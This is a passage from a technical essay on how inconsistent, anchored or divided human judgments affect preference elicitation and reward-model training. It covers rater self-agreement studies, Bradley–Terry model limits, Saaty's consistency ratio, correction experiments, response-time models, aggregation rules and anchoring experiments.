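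On the "much better" pairs, a rater's second answer agrees with the first 73.9% of the time. If all the changes were slips, the error rate would be 15%, and a model that always picked the response the rater truly prefers would match about 85% of the rater's answers. Such a model would predict the answers better than the rater's own second attempt, which can also contain a slip. The reward model in the study reached 72.8% on pairs of this kind, so it probably still had room to improve.

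Ghafouri and colleagues examined scores instead of comparisons, using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases where one rater had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and response were identical. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

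Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this division largely on the content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about and a celebrity's morals as something with several legitimate sides. A rater who hadn't read an answer properly would therefore have ended up in the same category as one who was torn. The 44 cases can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Scores can also drift while comparisons stay the same, because a rater who becomes stricter during the day will lower every score but may still prefer the same responses.

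Changes that go in one direction are more worrying, because they do not average out. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. This kind of inconsistency also seems hard to predict, because neither demographic traits nor political views explained much of it. The Helsinki experiment similarly found no typical reverser.

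Some judgments of AI text are more stable. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order, and their judgments remained highly consistent. But they were judging how similar two responses were, which does not require deciding how much added accuracy would justify a loss of warmth.

### What the Bradley–Terry model can represent

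The Bradley–Terry model is designed to handle random error. The limited evidence from repeat judgments fits its prediction that errors occur mainly between responses of similar value. Additional errors that are equally likely for every pair shrink the estimated differences but don't change the order. If one response's value is 3 higher than another's, raters should choose it 95% of the time. If a fifth of the answers then flip at random, that falls to 77%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.2.

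Wu observed the same thing in trained reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the models' accuracy at predicting preferences by less than one percentage point. Wu had to swap between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the preferred response's average lead. But when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest together, the models lost nearly all of the signal, so errors do much more damage when they consistently reverse close calls.

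The model can't represent a cycle, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. When fitted to the adviser who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, it gives all three places the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. These are the same predictions it would make for someone who is indifferent, even though the adviser has definite preferences on each day of the week. Adding the day as an input fixes the problem in this case. A reward model already takes the prompt as an input, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds facts about the user. Developers could add a reference point in the same way, if they knew what a rater was comparing the responses with.

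Pooling a rater's comparisons over time can also hide what the rater has learned. Suppose a rater prefers confident answers to cautious ones 80% of the time in the first week, then discovers how often the confident answers contain invented facts and prefers them only 20% of the time in the second. If both weeks contain the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores for confident and cautious answers are equal, even though the rater was never indifferent between them. The second week's comparisons alone show the rater's considered opinion clearly.

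Responses that a rater can't rank cause a subtler problem. Suppose raters who can't weigh humour against detail choose a funny response over a thorough one 50% of the time. Correcting a spelling mistake in the funny response leaves that split at 50%, but nearly all of them prefer the corrected version to the uncorrected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two 50% results mean that all three responses have the same score, so the model also predicts 50% for the corrected version against the uncorrected one. No set of scores fits all three results, so the trained reward model will get at least one of them wrong.

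Developers can extend the model with a separate error rate for each rater or a separate effect for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these extensions could account for much of the inconsistency, but they object to treating it all as one kind of noise. An answer that reflects no opinion should get no weight, but an answer that depends on the wording still contains information about the wording's effect. To distinguish the two, developers need answers to the same question asked at different times and in different words.

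## What to do with contradictions and disagreement

An analyst who finds that one person's answers conflict can measure how serious the conflict is, discard answers until the rest are consistent, ask the person again, or keep every answer and allow for mistakes. Operations researchers developed these methods for a single decision maker. In reward learning, the answers come from many people, and two raters can contradict each other without either making a mistake.

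### Measuring inconsistency

The best-known measure belongs to the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. For every pair of options, the decision maker states how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. If A is twice as good as B and B is twice as good as C, then A should be four times as good as C. Answers are consistent if this multiplication holds for every three options. Even careful people rarely achieve this, partly because the scale is so coarse. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) note in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that only 343 of the roughly 24 million possible sets of answers about four options are perfectly consistent.

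To measure the deviation, the analyst writes the ratios into a square table and computes its largest eigenvalue, *λ*. For *n* options, *λ* equals *n* if the answers are consistent and exceeds *n* if they are not. Saaty defined

consistency index = (*λ* − *n*) / (*n* − 1),

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index.

The random index is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random. It is 0.58 for three options and 0.90 for four. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio around 1 means the answers are about as inconsistent as random ones. With three options, the eigenvalue is *λ* = 1 + *t* + 1/*t*, where *t* is the cube root of (A to B) × (B to C) / (A to C).

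| A to B | B to C | A to C | *λ* | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.054 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.561 | 0.48 |

Saaty's usual limit for the consistency ratio is 0.1. The answers below compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, in that order. A person who answers 2, 2 and 8 exaggerates the last comparison but stays below the limit. A person who answers 2, 2 and 1/2 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and exceeds the limit by a wide margin. The answers 9, 9 and 9 score even worse, although they clearly rank A above B and B above C. To be consistent, this person would have to call A 81 times as good as C, but the scale ends at 9. The ratio measures inconsistency in how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so a high value need not mean that they have contradicted themselves about which option is better.

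The 0.1 limit had no theoretical basis, according to Obata and Shiraishi, and nobody has established that it means the same for three options as for ten. The result can also depend on which index is used. Brunelli (2015), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, compared two indices on 2,000 tables of six options and found tables that were extremely inconsistent by one index and almost consistent by the other.

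The form of a question also affects how coherent the answers are. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues had 120 students compare five universities. Some stated how many times better one university was, others stated a difference, and others gave a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The students who stated differences were the least coherent, so a consistency score depends on the question format as well as the person.

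Raters in reward learning usually say only which response is better, so there are no ratios to multiply. Developers could count reversals and cycles instead, but only if the data contain comparisons that could conflict. If a rater compares only two of the three pairs among three options, once each, the answers can't contradict each other. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, in which the usual method fills gaps in the table with the values that make the answers look most consistent. An analyst who keeps the ordinary random index will therefore accept too many tables as consistent. Rankings, such as those of the InstructGPT raters, hide inconsistency altogether, because an ordering of nine responses can't contain a cycle.

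### Discarding the fewest answers

Suppose a decision maker compares options scored on two criteria, as before, with a weight of *w* on the first. After three compatible answers comes a fourth that doesn't fit:

| Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|
| (8, 4) over (5, 6) | *w* above 0.4 |
| (6, 7) over (9, 2) | *w* below 0.625 |
| (4, 8) over (7, 5) | *w* below 0.5 |
| (8, 1) over (5, 8) | *w* above 0.7 |

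The analyst can drop either the last answer, which leaves *w* between 0.4 and 0.5, or the two middle answers, which leaves *w* above 0.7.

With more criteria such sets are hard to spot by eye. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, give a procedure for finding them:

1. The software keeps the new answer and gives each older answer a switch that removes it.
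2. It finds the smallest number of switches that makes the remaining answers compatible.
3. It records this set, forbids it, and searches for the next smallest.
4. When no sets remain, or the sets become too large to consider, it shows the decision maker the whole list, including the possibility of dropping the new answer.

In Mousseau and colleagues' example with eight constraints on two unknowns, the decision maker can restore consistency by giving up the newest constraint, the first and second, the second and third, or the third through sixth. They leave the choice to the decision maker, who may prefer to abandon two unimportant constraints rather than one important one. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) lets people attach a degree of confidence to each judgment and allows the software to relax judgments as well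 as delete them. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, 2013) similarly finds the fewest ratios that must change in Saaty's tables to bring the consistency ratio under 0.1.

Automatically deleting the smallest set of answers assumes that every answer is equally likely to be a mistake. If people err 10% of the time, the chance that one particular answer is the only mistake among the four is nine times the chance that two particular answers are the only mistakes. But if the bridge engineer has just heard about the hospital on the detour, the newest answer is the best informed, and the rule would delete it.

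Deleting an answer also makes the analyst too certain. If every value of *w* was equally likely at the start and the error rate is 10%, the probability that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 after the four answers is only 52%. An analyst who deletes the fourth answer treats that probability as 100%.

In reward learning, deleting the smallest set of answers that restores a fit may remove almost nothing and miss most of the mistakes. The four answers conflict because a single number has to fit them all. But a large neural network can assign scores that fit nearly any collection of answers about different responses, including careless ones, unless raters judged the same pair twice or completed a cycle.

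Developers filter judgments by other signs instead. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When the repeat test showed that people often changed their minds about responses they had called slightly better, it also dropped those judgments and the ties, leaving 291 to train and test its reward model. The filter removes much of the noise but also the only evidence about close calls, which a reward model often has to score during training.

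### Asking the person again

Saaty advised people over the inconsistency limit to redo their comparisons. This assumes that more consistent answers represent a person better. Linares (2009) tested that assumption in *Are inconsistent decisions better*. Eighteen graduate students compared five compact cars in pairs, overall and for their looks. An algorithm then removed the intransitive preferences and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better.

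An algorithm doesn't know what the students had in mind, so Linares suggested repeating the experiment with people correcting their own answers. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, took up the suggestion. Their participants compared five options in pairs, and anyone with a consistency ratio above 0.1 went through a revision:

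1. The software computes the scores that best fit all the answers.
2. It divides each stated ratio by the ratio of the two fitted scores, which shows how far the answer is out of line.
3. It invites the person to change the answer that is furthest out. Someone who declines gets the next one.
4. After every change it recalculates, until the ratio falls below 0.1 or the person has considered every answer.

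The procedure needs more than three options to identify which answer is wrong. For the answers 2, 2 and 8, the best-fitting scores make A 2.52 times as good as B, B 2.52 times as good as C, and A 6.35 times as good as C. Each answer differs from its fitted ratio by the same factor, 1.26, so the fit can't show which one is the mistake.

Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better*, report results for the full group of 62 people. One problem was how to travel from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of taste, and the other was the relative closeness of five cities to Portsmouth, which has a correct answer. At the end, those who had revised something saw three rankings without knowing where they came from, and chose the one that best represented their views.

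| | Original answers | Revised by the person | Corrected by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best, travel | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Chosen as best, distances | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Closest to the true distances | 18 | 6 | 7 |

The choices for travel are what we would expect if people picked at random. People were right to reject the algorithm's version of the distances. The correct score for Southampton, the nearest city, was 0.471. The average score was 0.423 from the original answers, 0.419 from the revised answers and 0.338 from the algorithm. The original answers were the most accurate for most people, but revising them barely changed the average error.

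Revision always improved consistency, but this is weak evidence of anything because the software had pointed to the answers that needed changing. The participants also learned nothing new between their first and second attempts. The experiments tested only whether students reconsider well when told that a ratio is above 0.1, which is different from an engineer reconsidering after hearing about the hospital.

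Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, propose catching conflicts earlier, with software that rejects strongly inconsistent answers as the person enters them. They tested the algorithm by simulation. With real people, such a rule would make the data look consistent even if the person had no settled view, and would erase evidence of their hesitation.

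### Allowing for mistakes and timing the answers

Bayesian updating keeps all the answers without asking the person to revise them, but the analyst has to decide how much to trust each one. Response time can help, because people tend to answer quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, build this into an additive value function. They use the Bradley–Terry model for the choice and add a probability for the time it took. In one version, the average time is

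e^(−*c*₁ × difference in value − *c*₂),

where *c*₁ describes how strongly the person speeds up on easy pairs and *c*₂ how fast they are in general. Suppose someone needs 30 seconds on average for a close pair and 10 for a clear one. An answer after 5 seconds is then about 2.2 times as likely for a clear pair as for a close one, and an answer after 40 seconds is almost five times as likely for a close pair. The slow answer still counts, but it now favours value functions that put the two options close together.

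Thirty students each made 30 comparisons between real mobile phone contracts, described on six criteria, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. Jiang and colleagues hid a fifth of each student's answers and predicted them from the rest. The best of nine model variants, which used both response time and attention, was right for 81.8% of the hidden answers, about 11 percentage points better than the same kind of model using choices alone. Adding only response time improved predictions under one assumption about how the times are distributed and slightly worsened them under another.

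The attention data are harder to interpret. In the model, people look longer at a criterion when the options differ little in value on it. But the students looked longest at the monthly fee, and Jiang and colleagues take long looks as a sign that a criterion matters. A criterion that matters should produce large differences in value, which in the model would mean shorter looks, so the two interpretations conflict.

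Reward learning researchers have begun to use response times as well. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones, without assuming any particular formula. Comparing times only within one rater's answers keeps a slow reader from looking undecided. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports a significant advantage over training on choices alone, on benchmarks for predicting which image people prefer.

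A paid rater can also answer quickly because they didn't read the responses. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a fast answer may be a rushed one. The risk is small for the engineer, who has every reason to read carefully. Among paid raters, a method that treats fast answers as confident ones would give the most weight to the least attentive, unless the developers first screen them out using questions with known answers. Response time also depends on length, since two long essays take minutes to read even if one is obviously better, so developers would have to compare times among pairs of similar length.

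### How often raters agree

None of these remedies starts from the possibility that two people want different things. Agreement rates give a first indication of how often they might, but the rates vary widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), raters judged 300 pairs of responses with ties allowed, and agreement approached 80%, compared with the 60% to 75% the paper cites from other work. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two raters agreed 56.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Krippendorff's alpha, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.118.

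*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label every turn of its conversations, and all five agreed on about 25% of the items. Unanimity is a strict standard, so this figure makes the disagreement seem greater than it is. Five people who each independently choose the usual label 76% of the time would be unanimous on only about a quarter of the items.

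Low agreement among raters can have at least three causes. Some raters may lack the skill to judge the answer, such as whether a proof is correct. Raters may also have different values, so that one prefers frankness and another prefers tact. Or the question may be unclear because the text is ambiguous or the instructions don't cover the case.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence that disagreement can come from unclear questions. The researchers had language models code texts that people had already coded in earlier studies. The models disagreed with people mainly on the texts that had divided the human coders, and they also disagreed with one another much more on those texts than on others. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. This is plausible for coding tasks,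 but a text that touches a contested value might also divide both people and models.

A more direct test is to compare how often raters agree with each other and with themselves. Two raters who want the same thing and slip equally often should match each other about as often as each repeats their own answers. If raters repeat their own answers 80% of the time but match each other only 70% of the time, slips can't explain the whole gap. These rates would fit a population where one pair of raters in six has opposite preferences on a typical question, because 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%.

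The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that even two people with identical tastes would disagree on about a third of such comparisons. Without a repeat test, researchers can't tell whether a 70% agreement rate between people reflects a divided public or individuals answering inconsistently.

### One score for a divided vote

Suppose 100 raters each compare the same two responses once, and 70 choose the first. The Bradley–Terry model puts the first response ahead by the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85. Two very different populations could produce this vote:

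| | Everyone leans the same way | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater chooses the first response | 70% for all 100 | 95% for 72 raters, 5% for 28 |
| Expected votes for the first response | 70 | 70 |
| Bradley–Terry score difference | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same answer if asked again | 58% | 91% |

Developers can distinguish the two columns by asking the same raters the same question twice, because people in the opposed groups hold firm views and mostly repeat their answers. Hiring more raters can't distinguish the columns if each rater answers only once.

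The difference matters when developers use the scores to train a language model. The standard objective, which Liu and colleagues set out, is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(*d*/*τ*), where *d* is the score difference and *τ* is the weight of the penalty. If both responses were equally likely at the start and *τ* is 0.1, a difference of 0.85 makes the first response nearly 5,000 times as likely as the second. A response that won 70% of the vote then reaches users 99.98% of the time. Users would want this if they all leaned the same way, but if there were two groups, the 28% who firmly prefer the second response would almost never get it.

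Response times could in principle distinguish the populations too. Psychologists often describe a choice with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a boundary for one option. With the boundaries that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the chance of each choice is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, and the average response time is tanh(*d*/2) / (2*d*). The average is then 0.24 units of time for the raters who all lean slightly towards the first response and 0.15 for those with firm but opposite preferences, so the opposed groups would produce the same split vote in about two thirds of the time.

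Agreement among raters can't replace response time for this purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues used it as the sign of a strong preference in their test on language data, so a split vote counted as a weak preference. That is right for the population that leans one way but wrong for the two opposed groups.

### What groups of decision makers do

Operations researchers who advise a committee also have to combine different preferences. In the analytic hierarchy process, they commonly take the geometric mean of the members' ratios. If one member says that A is four times as good as B and another says it is a quarter as good, the geometric mean is 1, which rates A and B equally. The arithmetic mean would be 2.125, which favours A only because the question compared A with B rather than B with A.

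The combined table can be perfectly consistent even if the members disagree on every comparison. Suppose one member answers 2, 2 and 4 for the three comparisons and another answers 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The group's ratios are then 1, 1 and 1, and its consistency ratio is 0. An analyst who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that the committee is firmly indifferent.

Voting rules avoid ratios but can produce different winners. Suppose 55 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins by majority, because 55 of the 100 people prefer it to each of the others. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a voter ranks it above another response. A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45, so B wins.

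When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count, even though nobody chose that voting rule. Fitted to these votes, it predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% did. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But B leads only because of the comparisons with C, and A would have come first if C had not been in the dataset. The developers therefore influence the result through the responses they happen to include.

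Pooling also gives more weight to people who complete more comparisons. A rater who completes 2,000 has twenty times as much influence on the reward model as one who completes 100, though working faster is hardly a good reason for someone's preferences to count more.

A committee can also handle disagreement without a formula. An analyst can keep each member's value function separate, find the options that everyone prefers to the present plan, and show the members where they differ. The members can then argue, trade concessions or learn from each other. In the Delphi method, they do this anonymously by answering questions, reading a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answering again. This works because the members have to live with one decision and can communicate with each other. Raters who work alone on different pairs have nobody to bargain with, and the users they represent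 are absent.

### Modelling errors and modelling people

The simplest adjustment to a reward model is a noise-robust loss, which assumes that some labels are wrong. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they replace the Bradley–Terry probability *p* with 0.05 + 0.9*p*. If the reward model scores the rejected response 5 points above the preferred one, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.11 under the robust loss. A single misclick on an easy pair therefore has little effect on the model.

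The same formula reduces the influence of answers from anyone who firmly disagrees with the majority. The loss function handles an answer from a rater in a 5% minority the same way as a misclick. A higher assumed error rate reduces the minority's influence further. If the developers assume that 20% of labels are flipped, a 70% vote implies that people truly choose the first response 83% of the time, and the score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.61. If they assume 30%, the same vote implies that everyone prefers the first response.

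Some models estimate a reliability for each rater. They multiply the score difference by a number *b*, so that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × *d*)).

A careful rater has a high *b*, and someone who guesses has a *b* of 0. This works well if raters differ in skill. But the model estimates reliability from how well a rater's answers fit everyone else's. If raters form two opposed groups, it will fit the larger group's preferences and give the smaller group a negative *b*, as if its members reliably picked the wrong response. Test questions can separate skill from dissent only on matters that have known answers.

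If raters differ in values, the model needs a separate score for each person or group. Developers can add a personal component to a shared reward model, so that a rater with few answers stays close to the average and one with many can depart from it. They can also let the model adapt to a person by giving it a few of that person's past choices as input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that this adaptation can't work for every type of person missing from the training data if the model sees only choices, and that adding response times removes the obstacle. Response times help because, under the drift-diffusion model, the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) divided by the average time equals 2*d*. This quotient keeps growing in proportion to the strength of the preference, while the probability of a choice flattens out. The proof assumes that people answer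 as the drift-diffusion model describes.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. Suppose everyone gives one response a score of 0.5, while another response gets 2 from three quarters of people and −4 from the rest. Both average 0.5, so a model that predicts only the average can't distinguish them. With a distribution, developers can prefer the response that nobody hates, or notice that the second suits some users well and that the choice between them should depend on who is asking. However, the model needs data that distinguishes differences of opinion from noise. One answer per pair from an anonymous rater isn't enough. Developers need several answers from identifiable people to the same or related questions.

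### Choosing whom to ask

When raters differ, developers can choose the rater as well as the query. If the raters differ in skill, developers can use the same calculation as for choosing a pair. Suppose two proofs are equally likely to be the correct one, and an expert picks the right one 95% of the time and an ordinary rater 70% of the time. The expert's answer provides 0.71 bits of information and the ordinary rater's 0.12, so it is worth paying the expert up to about six times as much per answer.

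The same calculation would be a mistake when applied to values. If developers favor the raters whose answers they can predict best, they will keep asking people who resemble the majority. They should instead consider whose preferences they still know little about, because a tenth answer from a small group can reduce that uncertainty more than a ten-thousandth from a large one. Information gain can help estimate what each group wants, but somebody still has to decide on other grounds how much each group should count.

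When a question is unclear, developers have to rewrite the instructions, because choosing better raters won't help. If the instructions don't say whether a joke in a legal answer is a fault, adding experts or widening the sample will produce more split votes. Developers should not pool answers from before and after the rewrite as if raters had answered the same question.

### Remedies for raters who never reconsider

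A decision maker in an interactive session can resolve a contradiction because they know what they want from the decision, or can work it out. Raters rarely get the chance to resolve theirs. The experiments by Ishizaka and Antoniades suggest that telling raters their answers are inconsistent would help little. It might even make the answers worse, since contractors paid by the task have a reason to enter whatever clears the message.

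Asking raters to reconsider is more promising when they get new information. If two raters disagree about whether a program works, the developers can run it and send the comparison back with the result. If they disagree about a fact, a checker can supply the source. Revising this way keeps what made revision useful to the engineer, and developers can limit it to disputed comparisons. It won't settle a disagreement between people who know the same facts but care about different things.

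Modelling rater error is the easiest approach to transfer to reward learning because it requires no extra work from raters. That also makes it easy to misuse, since a loss function treats slips, dissent and confusion alike unless developers collect data that separate them. Those data are not very expensive to collect. If OpenAI had given the same raters 5% of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts again some weeks later, the resulting 1,650 or so repeats would have been enough to estimate self-agreement to within two or three percentage points. Sending the same prompts to a second rater would have shown how much of the disagreement was between raters.

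Asking raters the same questions again could replace the consistency ratio, which can't be used directly when raters don't state ratios. If raters firmly repeat their own answers but still disagree with one another, better error models and more labels won't resolve the disagreement, only measure it more precisely. The developers then have to choose between a compromise, a majority rule and different responses for different users.

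## Anchoring on starting points and reference values

Anchoring is the influence of a starting point or reference value on later judgments. A person's answers can be free of contradictions and the same a month later, yet still depend on a number shown at the start. The effect is easiest to see when the number carries no information. In a 1974 experiment that Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) recount in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, while those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

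One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon, at the edge of what seems plausible. Another is that the number brings matching facts to mind. When researchers asked whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, people thought of BMWs sooner than Volkswagen Golfs. When the figure was 20,000 marks, they thought of the cheap brands first. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) similarly suggests that an anchor draws attention to what it shares with the thing being judged. The difference matters for reward learning because adjustment requires a scale, while a suggestion can bring facts to mind in any kind of question.

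### Anchoring, loss aversion and learning

Suppose the software first shows the bridge engineer a plan with a 45-day closure, and the engineer settles on 43 days. If it had started with a 35-day plan, the engineer would have settled on 37. Anchoring could explain this, but so could loss aversion, because after seeing the 45-day plan, paying more for a shorter closure feels like a loss. The engineer may also have learned from the first plan how long the work takes. If the contractor proposed 45 days because crews usually need that long, it makes sense to stay near that figure.

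Experiments can distinguish these explanations. If the engineer's choice follows the last two digits of a phone number, the cause is anchoring, because the digits give the engineer nothing to lose and no information about bridges. Loss aversion should disappear when no move requires giving anything up. An engineer who has learned from the opening plan should stop relying on it when told that the software picked it at random.

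### A fixed starting plan

In theory, the Zionts–Wallenius method leads to the same plan from any starting point, as long as the user's answers are consistent. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested this by having people schedule production with three conflicting goals. The starting plan significantly affected the final one when people used the Zionts–Wallenius method, but not when they used a free search method, which lets people look anywhere among the possible plans. Buchanan and Corner suspected that a method's structure determines how strongly it anchors its users.

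That is plausible, because the Zionts–Wallenius search ends when the person rejects every trade-off offered, so a few extra refusals near the start are enough to end it there. But each trade-off also requires the person to give something up, so loss aversion would produce the same refusals, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The lack of a significant effect under free search also doesn't mean that the starting point had no effect there.

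### Starting numbers and the shape of a value curve

Anchors can also distort the curve that converts a score on one criterion into value. To draw this curve for rent, an analyst looks for the midvalue, the rent that splits the range into two drops worth the same to the person. If a drop from 1,500 to 1,000 euros is worth as much to someone as a drop from 1,000 to 700, their midvalue is 1,000. The analyst usually begins by proposing a figure, which can act as an anchor.

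Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, varied that figure for 320 people choosing an imaginary flat by rent and commuting distance. One group first considered midvalues of 860 and 1,020 euros, and another considered 1,340 and 1,180. Two groups saw one low and one high figure, and the last group saw none. Everyone then named their own midvalue. The table shows the averages on a scale from 0, the lowest rent or shortest commute in the range, to 1, the highest rent or longest commute.

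| Figures shown first | Midvalue for rent | Midvalue for commute |
|---|---|---|
| Two low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Two high | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The midvalue for rent was higher in the high group than in the low group by 7% of the range, or 56 euros if the range is 700 to 1,500. Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread between people, was 0.59 for rent and 0.42 for commuting. With a *d* of 0.59, a random member of the high group names a higher figure than one from the low group about two times in three.

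Nearly all of the shift came from the high figures. The low group's answers ended up close to those people gave unaided, probably because the last low figure it saw was 0.40, near the unaided answer of 0.43. The last high figure, 0.60, was further away and could shift answers more. An analyst who happens to propose a figure near the person's own midvalue will therefore see little anchoring, even if the person is susceptible to it.

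Sun and colleagues conclude that showing people no figures, or both a low and a high one, reduces the bias. The rent results fit this conclusion well, but the commuting results fit it less well. In the commuting results, people who saw both figures answered like those who saw only the low one, and the differences among all five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

The usual consistency check does not detect anchoring, because it tests whether the steps within one person's curve match, and they can match perfectly on a curve that would have looked different after another opening question. The bent curves also changed how people's options scored. Before the experiment, participants had adjusted a third flat until they liked it as much as two others, so its value should have been 0.50. It averaged 0.52 in the low group and 0.59 in the high group. It was 0.54 even without an anchor,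 so anchoring was not the only source of error.

### Too small an adjustment from the worst level

An analyst can anchor people by choosing which criterion they adjust, even without proposing a figure. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commuting distance and 0.2 for distance to the shops. Rent ranges from 1,500 to 600 euros and the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres. Each euro saved is worth as much as the last, and so is each kilometre.

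In the standard trade-off procedure, the analyst starts from a flat that is as bad as possible on everything and asks how far the rent would have to fall to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres. The right answer is 540 euros, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the rent range. But the person starts at 1,500 euros and stops a sixth short of the right cut, at 450 euros. The analyst infers that the commute matters half as much as rent, when the true ratio is 0.6.

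The analyst could instead measure everything against the least important criterion, and ask how much shorter the commute would have to be to make up for the full improvement in distance to the shops. The right answer is 0.2/0.3 of the commuting range, or 6.7 kilometres. Again the person stops a sixth short, at 5.6. This makes each kilometre of commuting look more valuable than it is, so the commute gets a weight 1.8 times that of the shops instead of 1.5.

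Both versions also compare rent directly with the shops. If the person gets that comparison right, the weights are:

| | Rent | Commute | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Measured against the most important criterion | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Measured against the least important criterion | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The same mistake has opposite effects depending on which question is asked. If people say how much more rent they would pay for a shorter commute, an answer that is too low makes the commute seem less important to them than it is. If they say how much longer a commute they would accept for lower rent, an answer that is too low makes it seem more important. The best–worst tradeoff method asks both kinds of question and finds the weights that fit all the answers as closely as possible, so that the two errors offset each other.

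Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people both kinds of question. The middle criterion's average weight was 0.272 when measured against the most important criterion and 0.331, more than a fifth higher, when measured against the least important one. Between the same two conditions, the weight of the most important criterion fell from 0.592 to 0.553 and that of the least important fell from 0.135 to 0.116. All three shifts went in the predicted direction. The combined method gave weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116 for the most important, middle and least important criteria.

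To find out whether this mattered for decisions, they ranked random sets of five flats using each person's weights. The two versions' rankings had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order, so about three pairs in twenty were reversed. The combined method's rankings were closer to each version's rankings than those were to each other.

It is less certain that the combined weights are more accurate. They tend to lie between the other two sets because the method looks for a compromise, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. Both versions also include the comparison between rent and the shops. If the person in the example stops a sixth short there too, the weight for rent is 0.55 in one version and 0.52 in the other. Both are too high, so no compromise between them can reach the true weight of 0.50.

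Random errors could also explain part of the gap. In the version that measures against the shops, naming too short a distance raises the commute's weight more than naming too long a distance lowers it. In the example, answers that miss by a fifth of the range in either direction give an average weight of 0.31 in the shops version and 0.29 in the rent version, a gap of 0.02 without anchoring. Sun and colleagues found a gap of 0.06.

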